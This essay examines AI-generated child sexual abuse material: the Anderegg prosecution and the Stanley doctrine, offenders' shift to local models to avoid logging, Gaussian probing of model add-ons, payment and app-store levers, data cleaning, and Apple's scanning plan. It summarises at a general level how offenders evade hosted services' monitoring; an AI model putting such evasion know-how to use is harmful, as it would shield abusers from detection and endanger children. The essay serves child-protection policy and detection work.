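Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin, is the defendant in the leading American case on local generation. Police found him through a hosted service. According to the appeal court's opinion, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), Meta told NCMEC in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated CSAM. In the same messages, the user told the minor how he had made the pictures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* gives the recipient's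 age as 15.

Police linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant, and searched his home, laptop and other devices. The government alleges that he had installed Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, on the laptop and modified it to make sexual images of children. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them abuse material, according to The Independent. They also found the prompts he had typed to produce the images, but only because he had allegedly sent pictures through a service whose owner reported him.

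In May 2024 a grand jury charged a man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a child under 16. He faced up to 70 years in prison. GZERO Media (2024) described the case as the first federal prosecution over wholly AI-generated material of this kind. The government concedes that the images show no actual child, so it charged him under section 1466A, the obscenity statute.

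Anderegg argued that the First Amendment protected him from the possession charge. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court refused to extend that protection to CSAM made with real children, because a ban on possession protects the victims and shrinks the market for their abuse. The district judge, James Peterson, decided that *Stanley* applied to images of invented children and dismissed the possession charge. The government appealed.

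On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit agreed with the judge. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the court's reasoning in full. The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg had used interstate commerce, partly by downloading the software. The court answered that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults, and the court replied that the earlier ruling depended on where the material was, not on what the films showed.

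The Supreme Court had already rejected the government's other arguments, about harm to real children and the difficulty of prosecuting real CSAM, in *Ashcroft*. The Court had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had only repeated its earlier arguments.

The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing CSAM had made them think about contacting children directly, and 37% said they had tried to. The respondents were anonymous volunteers who had sought out abuse material, and the survey can't show whether viewing it caused their interest in contacting children or followed from it. Stronger evidence would be hard to produce, and the Seventh Circuit found other research inconclusive.

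Judge Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. He also raised an argument the government had not made. If developers train image models on real abuse photographs, demand for AI-generated images could increase demand for real ones, which would bring the case closer to *Osborne*. This argument is the most promising route for a future prosecution, but prosecutors would need evidence about how a particular model was trained.

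Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law for generative AI. The ordinary deadline for a petition was 23 November 2026. The government does not appear to have filed one, though it may have obtained more time. The production, distribution and transfer charges remain, and no jury has heard them.

The ruling gives limited protection to people who generate images at home, because they also produce them, and the production charge survived. It mainly helps people whom prosecutors can't show to have made, received or shared the images. Someone who gets a picture from a hosted service receives it over the internet, and *Stanley* does not protect receipt. The Eighth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children, according to Hall Approved's *United States v.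 Eddie Seaton*. A request to a hosted generator can therefore be an attempt at a crime even if keeping the same picture at home would not be one.

### Whether logging drives offenders to local models

Opponents of strict logging say that it pushes offenders towards local models, and some evidence suggests that logging does influence them. Internet Watch Foundation analysts have seen members of dark web forums advise one another against hosted generators, including xAI's Grok Imagine, citing surveillance, data retention and the risk of being traced. Some forums ban people who try to use these services.

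This shows that experienced offenders fear logs, which are partly meant to deter them, but it doesn't show that logging drove anyone to local tools. These communities valued anonymity long before AI services existed, and most of their members might have chosen local tools anyway. To establish displacement, researchers would need to find people who left a hosted service when it tightened its rules and carried on elsewhere. They could ask convicted offenders, or check whether downloads of abuse-related models rose after an announcement such as OpenAI's in November 2026.

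The forum evidence also suggests that the length of retention has little effect on displacement. Someone afraid of being traced has reason to avoid a service that keeps prompts for even a week, so a provider that shortens its retention for privacy reasons probably won't bring those people back.

Displacement does make logging less efficient. In the earlier invented example, a service logged 100 million requests to capture 1,000 real attempts. If 700 of those attempts moved to local models, the service would still log almost 100 million requests but capture only 300 attempts. The intrusion on privacy for each attempt caught would more than triple. This is a good reason to separate identities from stored prompts and to delete cleared conversations quickly. It would justify giving up logging only if the remaining attempts were unimportant.

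A man who asks a familiar chatbot to alter a photograph of a child he knows may be less careful than a member of an offender forum and just as dangerous. People who generate images locally also use ordinary services to share them, as Anderegg allegedly did, and hash matching can recognise an AI-generated image once NCMEC has added the image's hash to its lists. Open models are estimated to be several months behind the best hosted ones, although the gap is narrowing, so safeguards on hosted services keep the most capable tools away from offenders for a time.

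### Sites that share models

Someone who generates images locally must first get a model, often from a public website. Many of the models that worry investigators are small add-on files that adapt a general model to one subject. Most add-ons are harmless, such as one that imitates watercolour painting. A sharing site can remove the abusive ones before they spread, but it has to identify them first.

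Testers usually ask a model for the harmful output, but asking for CSAM risks prosecution in the United States. Arkansas exempts such testing from its own law, but, as Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a state can't protect testers from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour for companies that test their own models. Offenders might pose as testers, so she would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

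A team from MIT and Thorn has found a way to check adapted models without making any images. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes the technique, called Gaussian probing, which the team presented in July 2026. The researchers feed the model random numbers instead of a prompt, record how its internal layers transform them at several points, and stop before it produces a picture. The averaged results show how an add-on has changed the model's behaviour. The team compared these patterns with those from add-ons already known to make CSAM, other harmful images or safe content, across variations of three types of model. The method correctly identified every add-on made for CSAM.

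A method that scores perfectly on a test may still make mistakes in daily use, where abusive add-ons are rare among the thousands that people publish each month. If a site receives 5,000 new files a month and the method wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 50 innocent creators would have a file held for review. That is tolerable, because holding a file does far less damage than a police report, and a moderator can read the file's description before deciding. The site should report the uploader only if other evidence supports it.

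The method is also limited to detecting models that someone has specialised for abuse. A general model that can produce CSAM without an add-on would need a different test, and a file that circulates only on a private forum never reaches a site that could check it. Police could still use the method to find out what a model on a seized computer was made to do.

### App stores, payment firms and training data

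Apple and Google can make "nudify" apps, which make sexual images from ordinary photographs, harder for children to find by removing them from their stores. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 such apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's in January 2026. But most of these apps send the photograph to a company's computers, so their operators are usually hosted providers that can filter and report requests themselves. App stores have little influence over desktop software installed from elsewhere.

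Payment firms can affect both local models and encrypted services. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people in May 2025. Such a ban protects children as well as adults, because offenders have made models of named children. But card companies can't block payments made in other ways, and one seller quoted by the Internet Watch Foundation accepted only cryptocurrency. Payment firms' decisions are also hard to appeal, and a firm that wants to avoid trouble may cut off lawful adult material along with abuse material.

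Developers can act earlier by cleaning their training data. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a huge list of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. The organisation behind the list withdrew it, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. Cleaning the data for future models does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

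Removing abuse images from the training data may not be enough even for a new model, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Thorn therefore treats a model that can depict both children and nude adults as capable of producing CSAM. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that her team tested this kind of filtering on a harmless subject. After the team removed about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. This preliminary result suggests that filtering has to be nearly complete to work, and that developers should also test the finished model.

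### Laws against tools made for abuse

The UK is making it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI model designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence, announced in February 2025, is part of the Crime and Policing Bill, which was expected to become law within weeks when the Internet Watch Foundation published its 2026 report. The government has also moved to let approved bodies, including the foundation, test whether AI models can generate such material.

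An offence of this kind fills a gap in the law on local generation. If police find a model trained on a known victim, they can charge its owner without finding a picture made with it. The offence also covers people who build and sell these models but never generate an image. Without the word "designed", it could reach anyone with a general-purpose image model. Prosecutors will need evidence of purpose, such as the training images, the file's name or the seller's description.

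The United States has no federal offence aimed specifically at such models, although Texas and Wyoming have state laws. The EU has been negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, adapting, possessing or distributing them. None of these laws would alert police to a model on someone's laptop, so investigators would still depend on tips, forums and reports from other services.

### AI services that cannot read prompts

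Most services encrypt a prompt on its way to the company, then decrypt it to run the model. Confidential computing also protects the prompt during processing by handling it inside a sealed part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot see into. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed statement of which software is running there. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, applies a similar idea, and Meta and Google introduced comparable systems in 2025. Another approach, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but it has been far too slow for large models.

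The table compares what each design leaves behind.

| Design | Who can read the prompt | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | The provider | Prompt log, account and IP address |
| Zero data retention | The provider's software, during processing | Account records; flagged content at some companies |
| Confidential computing | Only the sealed software | Account and connection records; perhaps an alert |
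| Local generation | Only the user | Whatever is on the device |

A sealed service can still prevent harm. The model can refuse a request, and a classifier inside the sealed area can block an image before it leaves. The software could also suspend an account after several refusals without any employee seeing the user's words. Sealing mainly limits reporting, because an alert without those words gives the company little to report. A suspended user who appeals would have to show the conversation to a reviewer, since the company has no copy.

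A company could instead program the sealed area to release any flagged prompt to its reviewers. It could then report attempts to generate abuse material, but it could no longer promise that nobody reads what users type. If more than 99 in 100 first flags are wrong, as in the earlier example, most of the released prompts would come from innocent people who had chosen the service for its privacy. Requiring several strong flags from the same account would release far fewer prompts but would miss people who ask only once. Any company that does this should say so plainly and let independent experts check the software.

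### Scanning on the user's device

The remaining option is to check material before it leaves the user's device. Apple proposed the best-known version on 5 August 2021, for photographs uploaded to iCloud. The phone would make a fingerprint of each photograph, compare it with fingerprints of known CSAM supplied by NCMEC and another child-protection organisation, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple would not be able to read any of the results until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check the images, disable the account and report it to NCMEC. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

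More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. They were mainly concerned that a government could require Apple to add other images, such as political ones, to the list. Apple said it would refuse such demands. Within two weeks, researchers produced two different pictures with the same fingerprint, though a person reviewing the matches would have noticed the mistake. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also offered users end-to-end encryption for their stored photographs.

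Child-protection groups objected to the reversal. NCMEC had called the plan a "game changer". In 2023 the Heat Initiative, an American campaign group, pressed Apple to bring detection back, and Apple replied that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to broader surveillance. Campaigners pointed out that Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made about 1.5 million. In December 2024 a survivor sued Apple on behalf of thousands of others, arguing that the company had let images of their abuse spread by failing to use the tool it had built.

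Apple's system would have looked only for pictures that trained staff had already confirmed as abuse material, though its critics often described it as if it would judge every family photograph. But the critics were right that the same mechanism could search for anything added to its list of images, and a promise to refuse government demands protects users less than being unable to meet them. The Internet Watch Foundation now recommends checking for known images before encryption to prevent their upload. Blocking a file without reporting the user would answer part of the privacy objection, though a government could still seek to change the list. EU governments are having a similar argument about encrypted messages.

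The dispute over Apple's plan is a poor guide for AI prompts, because matching known images would not catch a typed request or a picture that a local model has just made. To catch those, a device would have to run a classifier over what its owner writes and creates, including diaries and medical photographs never meant for anyone else. The classifier would make different errors from a fingerprint match, and careful offenders could avoid it by using a computer without it. Checking for known images at upload is defensible if outsiders can inspect the list, but scanning everything people write or generate on their own devices is not, because it would expose far more private material than Apple's plan and still miss the most careful offenders.
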